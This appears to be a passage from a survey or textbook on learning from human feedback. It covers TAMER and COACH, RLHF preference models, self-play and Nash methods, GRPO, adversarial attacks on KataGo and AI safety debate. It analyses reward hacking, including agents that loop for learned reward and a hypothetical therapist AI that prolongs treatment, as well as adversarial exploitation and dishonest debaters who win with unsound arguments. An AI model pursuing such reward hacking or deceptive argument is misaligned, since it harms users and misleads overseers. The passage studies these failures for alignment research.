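MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's behavior by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed them how it behaved. After every step, the participant set a slider between punishment and reward, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50.

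The dog's behavior was in fact fixed in advance. Whichever kind of dog it was, it walked its usual route twice, then took the "alright" route on the third attempt. The table gives the marks for the first step of that third attempt, which was the same step for everyone.

| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean mark | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

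The marks after bad behavior differed significantly from those in the other two groups, so TAMER's assumption fails here. The advantage fits the marks better, but not perfectly. A mediocre step from a dog that is always mediocre has an advantage of about zero, so the dog that used to be good should have received the lowest marks. The lowest average went to the dog that was mediocre throughout, although the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Participants with the always-mediocre dog may have marked it lower because they had already corrected it twice and watched it ignore them.

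Participants gave the formerly bad dog the highest marks. If they had mainly expected the dog to carry on as before, they should have marked the formerly bad one lowest, because it was the one likely to walk into the green next. Comparison with past behavior therefore seems to have affected the marks more than any such forecast.

A trainer may also be wrong about the learner's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer would have to look inside the learner to give exact advantages, and in practice can only estimate its policy by watching. The trainer's feedback therefore depends on the policy they believe the learner has.

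### When the algorithm assumes the wrong meaning

MacGlashan and colleagues showed what can go wrong when they trained a small wheeled robot with TAMER. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying near the ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When they put both objects in front of it, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

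TAMER treated the single reward as a low rating. Suppose it estimated the value of staying at 8 and driving forward at 6. A reward of 1 counts as evidence that staying is worth only 1. If the estimate moves halfway there, it falls to 4.5, below the estimate for driving forward. But the trainer meant "yes, keep doing that", and gave less praise because the robot no longer needed much. With COACH, any positive reward makes the action more likely, so reduced praise doesn't cause this problem.

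In a wider comparison, the robot learned five behaviors with COACH in under two minutes each. With TAMER it learned only the three that didn't have to be built up from simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, as COACH assumes trainers do. Separately, TAMER failed at one behavior because it can't reinforce a long run of earlier actions. The comparison shows that learning suffers when feedback doesn't match what the algorithm assumes, but it doesn't show that COACH would do better with an ordinary trainer.

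The opposite mismatch can also do harm. A trainer who judges each move by what a perfect walker could achieve would praise the path along the cliff edge. COACH would treat that praise as evidence that the path suits the current learner, and would train the learner to walk there even though it still slips.

Other algorithms treat marks as rewards to add up. A dog that learned this way and was praised for each step towards the goal could earn more praise by stepping back and forth than by reaching it. MacGlashan and colleagues note that earlier researchers had often seen such loops. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes an algorithm of this kind that learned useful policies when the trainer's marks were consistent and worse ones when the marks were inconsistent. Marks that depend on the learner's current policy will be inconsistent for such an algorithm, because the same action earns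 different marks at different times.

One interpretation is unlikely to fit every trainer. According to the survey, some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mostly punish. The meaning of silence also varies. In one experiment, researchers told trainers that the learner would take silence either as approval or as disapproval, and the learner did well only if it interpreted silence the way the trainers had been told it would.

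### Comparing two pieces of behavior

Many developers now ask people for comparisons instead of marks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person typically sees two short pieces of behavior, called partial trajectories, and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward function to many such choices and trains the AI to maximize it. This requires a model of how people choose. The usual one gives each trajectory a score and assumes that:

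P(person picks 1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of 1 − score of 2))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Researchers disagree about what the score is. In the formulas below, r is the reward that expresses the person's goals, and the sums run over the steps of the trajectory.

- Partial return: Σ r(s, a). The person counts only what happens within the trajectory. Most RLHF research assumes this.
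- Cumulative advantage: Σ [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)], where V* is the value of a state under the best possible policy. The person judges how far each action falls short of the best one. The same quantity with the sign reversed is called regret, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed it as a model of human choice.
- Bootstrapped return: Σ r(s, a) + V(final state). The person counts what happens within the trajectory and adds their own estimate, V, of what will follow. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed this version, in which V can be wrong.

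Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Trajectory A takes one step and ends at the left edge of a grid, and trajectory B takes two steps. A person prefers B if they think the left edge is a dead end, but A if they think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

In an invented example, a robot is in a corridor of seven squares. It starts on the second square from the left, and the treasure is on the rightmost square. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10. A moves one square left, and B moves two squares right.

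| Score | A, dead end | B, dead end | A, wraps around | B, wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Partial return is higher for A whatever the person believes, because A is shorter. Bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage are higher for B if the person believes in the dead end, and higher for A if the person believes that the corridor wraps around. The gap between A and B is also the same under both scores, because cumulative advantage equals bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state. This holds when outcomes are certain, both trajectories start in the same state, and V is the optimal value.

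### Recovering the goals of someone who is mistaken

Suppose the corridor doesn't wrap around, but the person thinks it does and picks A. An algorithm that assumes cumulative advantage and uses the real map can fit this choice only by adjusting the reward so that moving left is best. It therefore infers that the person wants something at the left edge, and the robot goes there and stays.

An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return fits two functions, r and V, to the choices. The person's mistake ends up in V, as a high value for the left edge, and r still gives its large reward to the treasure. The developer can then discard V and let the robot plan with r and the real map. The algorithm can separate r and V because a reward counts at every step of a trajectory, while V counts only once, at the end. If two trajectories end in the same state, V cancels out and the choice depends only on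 the rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. It must be possible to express the person's goals as a reward function, and the person must prefer one trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. That imagined future can involve any policy and any environment, as long as the starting point doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. The person can therefore be wrong about both the environment and what the AI will do next.

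They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The two people made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the imagined future mattered more, and faster when both trajectories ended in the same state.

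The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, and the result depends on that. According to Marklund and Van Roy, the table shows whether the algorithm recovers the person's goals from unlimited data.

| How the person really chooses | Algorithm assumes partial return | Assumes cumulative advantage | Assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
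| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, correct or wrong beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it can't help if the person judges each action against a mistaken idea of the best action. The proof also assumes that a person imagines the same future for every choice. People who watch an AI improve will probably expect more of it, as the virtual dog experiment suggests, and their choices from early and late in training would then reflect different versions of V.

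### Evidence from human choices

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 map. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. Coins and roadblocks changed the score slightly. The researchers taught participants the rules, showing the rewards as dollar amounts, and asked them to choose between pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

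Each model's score is its average prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Guessing scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the actual choice. Regret is therefore the better model, although neither predicts individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed, which partial return can't explain.

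The reward functions learned with regret also led to better driving. With large sets of choices, both models produced nearly optimal policies, but with small sets the regret model did so more often. The comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs only to help that model. Without those pairs, it produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

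These results show that people consider what could happen after a clip ends, but not how they do it. Each move in the game had only one possible outcome, so regret could be measuring either the quality of the decisions or the prospects at the end. Both versions also use the values of the best possible policy. The study didn't test whether people instead imagine the AI continuing to act as it usually does, as COACH would suggest.

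Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether researchers can change which score people follow. In one experiment with a similar game and only nine people per group, they changed just the question. People asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" chose significantly more in line with partial return than people asked which path they preferred. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved choices slightly towards regret, but not significantly.

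Training had a stronger effect. Ten people learned to calculate partial return and ten learned to calculate regret, and both groups' choices moved significantly towards the score they had learned. When new participants learned a score in one game and then made choices in another, only training in partial return had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. People without this training already followed regret fairly closely.

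A developer who wants people to judge soundness instead of making forecasts can therefore make some progress by asking them to. But none of these experiments varied what people expected the van to do after the clip ended. The virtual dog experiment comes closer to testing the effect of such expectations, because it changed what people knew about the learner and kept the action the same.

### A forecast learned as if it were a reward

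If people's choices include a forecast and the algorithm assumes that they don't, the forecast ends up in the learned reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how. Suppose a person compares two single steps from the same state, one to state x and one to state y, and chooses by bootstrapped return. The choice then depends on V(x) − V(y), but the algorithm assumes partial return and attributes the choice to a difference in reward between x and y. With enough such comparisons, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. With longer trajectories, it is a mixture of reward and value.

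A small example shows why this matters. An agent moves among three states:

- The common state pays 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability on each step and moves to the instrumental state.
- The instrumental state pays −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state.
- The terminal state pays a large reward, M, and then sends the agent back to the common state.

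The instrumental state gives a reward of −1 per step, but the agent has to pass through it to reach the positive reward in the terminal state. Suppose M = 20 and the probability of leaving the common state is 1/100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, which the agent gets by staying in the instrumental state.

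Under the best policy, the instrumental state has a value of about 18.63 and the terminal state 19.81, measured relative to the common state. The instrumental state is almost as valuable because it is only one step from the terminal state. The table shows what happens if the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and these values.

| Weight on value | Learned reward, instrumental state | Learned reward, terminal state | Learned reward per step if the agent keeps moving | Learned reward per step if it stays in the instrumental state |
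|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 5% | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 |

With a weight of 5%, the agent still does what the person wants. Above about 6%, it does best by moving to the instrumental state and staying there, which is the worst possible outcome for the person. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight, however small, leads to this result if M is large enough and the agent leaves the common state rarely enough.

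The cause is double counting, as in the two-room task where adding up Q-values sent the learner to the wrong room. The value of the instrumental state represents a single future reward of 20. An agent that receives this value as a reward on every step is credited with the same future reward repeatedly, without ever having to obtain it.

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in any environment where high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can occupy some high-value, low-reward states as often as it likes. They point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but stopped at the top rung and stayed there. But their proof covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that in realistic settings the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average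 of reward and value.

### Why mistaking an advantage for a reward does less harm

The outcome is different if people's choices follow cumulative advantage. In the three-state example, moving on always has an advantage of 0, waiting in the common state has −0.19, and staying in the instrumental state has −1.19. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards correctly keeps moving, because using any policy's advantage as the reward doesn't change which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove this for the optimal advantage in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The result holds in that case because the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has less.

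They suggest that this is why RLHF works as well as it does, even though it usually assumes partial return and people don't choose that way. But the proof requires exact advantages, and learned ones contain errors. One kind of error can't be detected from the data. Adding 0.1 to the score of every step raises the totals of two equally long trajectories by the same amount, so the predicted choice between them stays the same. But in a task that can end, it can completely change the best policy. The agent does best by never finishing if it gains a little on every step, and by finishing as soon as possible, even badly, if it loses a little.

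Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated choices in 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that added up the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. They correctly predicted which type of agent would do better in 73 of those, based on whether the agent could gain learned reward by going round in a loop and whether the best policy finishes the task.

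Choosing the action with the highest advantage in each state avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest. If a developer wants to add the scores up, it helps to include imaginary steps with zero reward after the end of the task in the trajectories that people compare. This brings the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero, but not exactly to zero.

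### Chat models

When people compare answers from a chat model, the action is usually a whole reply. What follows depends on the user as well as the model, because the user may answer, ask for changes or leave.

Knox and colleagues examined the methods behind ChatGPT, Llama 2 and similar models. Developers fitted a score to people's choices between replies, then trained the model to maximize the score of each reply rather than the total over a conversation. The training code is the same whether the score is a reward for that reply alone or an advantage, which already includes the reply's effect on later turns. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but needs no justification if it is an advantage.

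On the second interpretation, a model learns to account for the rest of the conversation only because raters do. Raters have to imagine how the conversation will go, and they can get it wrong. Suppose a user asks for a shorter version of a report but doesn't say who will read it. The model can ask who the readers are, or it can guess and write a draft. Say a draft based on a guess satisfies the user half the time, and one written after the user answers satisfies them 80% of the time.

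If every user answers, asking has a value of 0.80 and guessing 0.50. If half of the users leave without answering, the value of asking falls to 0.40 and guessing is better. A rater who pictures a patient user will prefer the question, while one who pictures a user in a hurry will prefer the draft. The value would also fall if the model were bad at using the answer. A judgment of soundness would be whether the request was ambiguous enough to justify a question, given what the model knew at the time. (The rater's choice also depends on the rival reply, as with any win rate.)

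Comparing whole conversations would give raters more information. But according to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most RLHF for language models still deals with single replies, and as far as they know, developers have not yet widely used preferences between multi-turn interactions in training.

### Rewards from simulated later turns

A developer can also replace the rater's imagination with a simulation. One language model plays the user, the chat model continues the conversation from the reply under test, and the developer scores the result. The reward for the reply is the average score over several simulated conversations. CollabLLM, a method that Wu, Galley and colleagues published in 2025, works in this way. (Developers can also show a simulated outcome to human raters before they judge the reply.)

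This is the sampled-completion procedure for reasoning steps with a user added, so the score depends on two policies and changes when the chat model improves or the developer changes the simulated user. If real users behave differently from the simulated one, the score has the same kind of error as a reward model used with a different policy, and more simulations can't fix it. In the example, a simulated user who always answers gives the question a score of about 0.80. If half of the real users leave, its true value is 0.40, so the developer would train the model to ask the question when it should guess instead.

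The developer also has to avoid adding up these forecasts over a conversation as if they were rewards. If the model asks two questions in a row, each with a forecast of 0.80, and then writes a good draft that scores 1, the total is 2.6, compared with only 1 for writing a good draft straight away. The model would learn to keep asking questions, as the agent in the three-state example learns to stay in the instrumental state.

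Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist with the same problem. It treats patients who have compulsions, such as washing their hands too often, by asking them to hold off for a minute, then for longer each time. Its reward function is based on people's choices between transcripts of therapy sessions, so it is likely to reward the short delays that usually lead to recovery. Patients who recover stop coming, which ends the rewards, so the therapist can get more reward by asking for one-minute delays indefinitely than by curing them. If the developer instead rewarded only the change in a patient's prospects from one session to the next, repeating an exercise that no longer helped would bring no reward.

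## Win rates against other responses and players

A rater who chooses between two replies is judging each against the other, so how often people prefer a reply depends on its rivals. Write P(y beats y′) for the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response y to response y′, and count a response against itself as 50%. The win rate of y against a policy π is then an average over the responses that π produces:

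P(y beats π) = Σ π(y′) · P(y beats y′), summed over the responses y′

Here π only supplies the rivals.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

| Rival policy's probabilities for A, B and C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 64% | 50% | 36% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 36% | 64% | 50% |

The first entry is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.64. A goes from first place to last, although its text and the raters' tastes are the same in both rows.

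Such a cycle can arise even when each rater is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people. One ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

It is less clear how common cycles are in practice. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the answers of several language models and found very few cycles between whole models. But the models' ranking depended heavily on which one was used as the fixed rival.

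### One fixed score per response

Most RLHF methods avoid this dependence by giving each response a single score and using the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula as for choices between trajectories. This model can't represent the cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

If a developer fits the model to such preferences anyway, the scores depend on which responses the raters compared, even though the model looks policy-independent because it takes only one response as input. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the data. With the first policy in the table, A scores about 0.59 more than B, so the model predicts that A beats B 64% of the time. With the second policy, A scores about 1.17 less than B, so the model predicts 24%. The true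 figure is 70% in both cases.

When preferences do fit the Bradley–Terry model, a response's win rate still depends on its rivals. In another of Munos and colleagues' examples, the middle response of three wins 67% of the time against the weakest and 18% against the strongest. But the ranking of responses by win rate can't change, because a response with a higher score does better against every rival.

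### Training against the current policy

Some developers accept cycles and train on win rates directly. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, which in this setting is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the example, the equilibrium policy produces A, B and C with probability 1/3 each.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, look for the equilibrium by making the model compete with itself. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a small preference model compares them with one another. Training then aims for:

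log(new probability of y / old probability of y) = η · (win rate of y against the old policy − 1/2)

The number η sets the step size. A response with a win rate of 64% becomes more likely, and one with a win rate of 36% becomes less likely.

In the cyclic example, this process never settles. With very small steps, the product of the three probabilities stays constant and the policy loops. If it starts with mostly B, it moves to mostly A, then mostly C, then back to mostly B. The two policies in the table are stages of the same loop, so training reinforces A at one stage and discourages it at the other. With larger steps, the swings grow.

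Wu and colleagues' convergence proof allows for this, because it covers the average of all the policies produced during training, not the last one. The average approaches the equilibrium, but to use it, a developer would have to keep every old version of the model and pick one at random for each answer.

With Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' method, the last policy converges to the equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes distance from the initial policy. The rivals come from a blend of the current policy and the initial one. Each update also starts from that blend, which repeatedly pulls the policy back towards the initial one and damps the swings. The convergence proof assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

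The table compares several methods on a summarizing task. It shows how often each trained model's summaries won, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge.

| Model | Against the initial model | Against the RLHF model | Against the Nash-MD model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 99.0% | – | 40.2% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| Nash-MD, with a little of the initial policy blended in | 98.2% | 59.8% | – |
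| Trained only to beat the initial model | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% |

RLHF did slightly better than Nash-MD against the initial model, but Nash-MD won most of their direct comparisons. The last model beat the initial one 94% of the time but lost heavily to the others, so a high win rate against a weak opponent is poor evidence of strength. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't establish which method is better, because RLHF and the Nash methods used different learned models of preference.

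### What an equilibrium leaves out

The equilibrium's guarantee covers every possible rival, including excellent ones, but it concerns only what the judge prefers. If raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain right one 60% of the time, and those are the only two options, the equilibrium policy always gives the wrong answer. It would do the same if the figure were 51%. (The same gap between winning and being right arises when AI systems argue in front of a judge.)

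A policy's win rate against itself is 50% by definition, however good or bad its answers are, so measuring progress requires a different opponent. After self-play training, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral won 28.5% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo in a test that corrects for length. Wu and colleagues report that this was a gain of more than 11 percentage points, measured against one opponent and by one judge.

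Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium reflects the variety of people's tastes better than a reward model does. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. The equilibrium policy produces all three responses about equally often, while a policy trained on a reward model always produces the same one, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can change which one. The variety comes from the cycle, however, and if one response beats each of the others 51% of the time, the equilibrium policy produces only that response. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that a broad class of these games can't make a policy's probabilities match people's preferences exactly.

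Judge errors are another problem. According to *S-SPPO* (2026), self-play training becomes unstable when the preference model confidently picks a winner between responses that mean practically the same thing.

### Group-relative advantages

A score can also depend on rivals when the underlying reward doesn't. GRPO, the training method that gives every token in a solution the same advantage, samples a group of responses to each prompt from the current policy and scores each one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of response i as:

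A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a fixed reward model gives an answer a reward of 0.6. Early in training, the answer appears in a group with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the answer's advantage is +1.41, so training makes it more likely. Later, after the policy has improved, the same answer appears in a group with rewards of 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean is now 0.8 and the answer's advantage is −1.41, so training makes it less likely.

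Neither the baseline nor the division changes the order within a group. As with other advantages, the moving baseline helps training, but a negative advantage does not mean that the answer is bad.

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the sign of an answer's advantage can't flip this way, because a right answer never scores below the group's mean. Only the size of its advantage changes. When a share p of the group is right, a right answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), which is 2.65 if one answer in eight is right and 0.38 if seven are. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training.

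Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If one answer in a group of eight gets a reward of 0.1 and the other seven get 0, its advantage is 2.65, the same as a perfect answer would get in its place. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.

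### KataGo and the opponent it didn't expect

In the board game Go, a win-rate estimate can be badly wrong when the opponent changes. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learns by playing against itself. The value head of its neural network learns to predict who will win those games. The value head's estimate is therefore a policy value for a game in which KataGo plays both sides. A judgment that didn't depend on the opponent would assume the best possible replies, but nobody can calculate those in Go.

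Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict its replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, mostly by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely.

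The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the new rule in place. This one leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. Its success depends on how much KataGo searches before each move, measured in visits to possible future positions:

- 100% of 1,000 games with no search
- 97.3% of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits, when KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players
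- 82% of 50 games with 1 million visits
- 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer

In games that the adversary won, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The high estimate may have been a fair forecast for a game between two copies of KataGo, since the other copy would probably have missed the capture too.

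The adversary does not play sound Go, and amateurs beat it. But it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, so these players form the same kind of cycle as A, B and C.

People can learn the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, beat KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage. In July 2026 the top-ranked professional, Shin Jin-seo, received two stones from KataGo, lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won the match 2–1, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). The following month another champion, Ke Jie, said that people could now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes Ke as calling this a bug in the programs, but doesn't identify the versions.

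### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. The table gives the results of new attacks on each defense, including one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

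| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
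| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. Each defense also worked well against the attacks used to build it. But none stopped new attacks, most of which were variations on the ring that a human player could easily handle.

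The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. An idealized form of self-play would, in theory, reach an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo's usual opponent misjudged rings in the same way, so the mistake rarely hurt KataGo in ordinary training games.

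## Debate: winning an argument and having a sound one

Self-play gave KataGo a clear training signal because the rules of Go determine who wins. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a similar way to train AI systems on arguments, called debate, in which a judge picks the winner. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. The judge, either a person or a weaker model, then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty. They designed debate for questions that the judge couldn't answer alone.

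"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, the judge can settle the debate by checking one fact about passports.

The reward depends on the whole debate, so the score for Bob's opening answer depends on what he and Alice say next. Irving and colleagues also considered judging each statement separately, but warned that this may be much harder. An amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. Debate therefore uses a policy-relative score when the judge can't assess soundness directly. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

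### One false claim among a hundred

Suppose a model defends a false answer with an argument of 100 claims. The conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. The judge has time to check only one claim, and accepts the argument unless the opponent points to the false one. The current opponent finds it in 20% of debates.

- The argument's win rate under current play is 80%.
- Its value under best play is 0, because a perfect opponent always points to the false claim.
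- The answer is false, whoever debates it.

Suppose the model could instead defend the true answer, but it writes a valid argument for it in only 70% of attempts and loses the rest. The table shows which choice training would favor as the opponent improves.

| Opponent finds the flaw in | Flawed argument wins | Attempt at an honest argument wins | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of debates | 80% | 70% | The flawed argument |
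| 30% | 70% | 70% | Neither |
| 60% | 40% | 70% | The honest attempt |
| 100% | 0% | 70% | The honest attempt |

The flawed argument's score falls because the opponent is also rewarded for winning, and so learns to find flaws. Debate relies on this decline, which makes the score more accurate as training continues.

An argument for a true answer can also be unsound. If the answer in the example were true, the second column wouldn't change, because this judge rules on the argument. If a judge rules only on the answer, the opponent has to do more than find a flaw in the argument. In the algebra example, a critic who points out the sign error in step B hasn't shown that the final answer of 24 is wrong.

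### What best play guarantees

Irving and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, best play leads to the truth. They model the judge as an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one model offers evidence and H checks it, they can settle the problems in a class called NP. If two models debate, they can settle every problem in PSPACE, the much larger class (as far as anyone knows) of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each such problem there is a judge H for which the answer to question q is yes exactly when:

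∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ after which she can answer whatever Bob says, at every turn, so that the judge finally accepts. Alice can therefore force a win if the answer is yes, and Bob can force one if it is no.

For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes there are below about a million. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which half. They repeat this with the half he chose. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

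Bob has to know in every round which half is wrong. If he guessed, and Alice kept the error in only one half each time, he would find it with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Her lie would then almost always win, though it always loses to a Bob who makes no mistakes. A computer can easily count the primes below a million, but no known method is fast enough to count the primes below a number hundreds of digits long.

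The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the right algorithm without error. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments. They hope that nearly perfect play would also be honest, but don't prove it.

"AI safety via debate" reports a test of what happens when the debaters are strong and the judge is weak. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, which it chose in advance. They took turns revealing a total of six pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and the honest program won 88.9% of the debates.

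The programs simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, so they probably played close to their best. The liar still won 11.1% of the time, often by making a 5 look like an 8 or a 4 look like a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that a rule of the game caused this. The honest program could have ruled out an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules let it reveal only pixels that weren't black. If the judge or the rules are flawed, a false answer can win even when both sides play their best.

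### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and as far as they could tell, it affected every physics question they had been studying.

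They also give a recipe from formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

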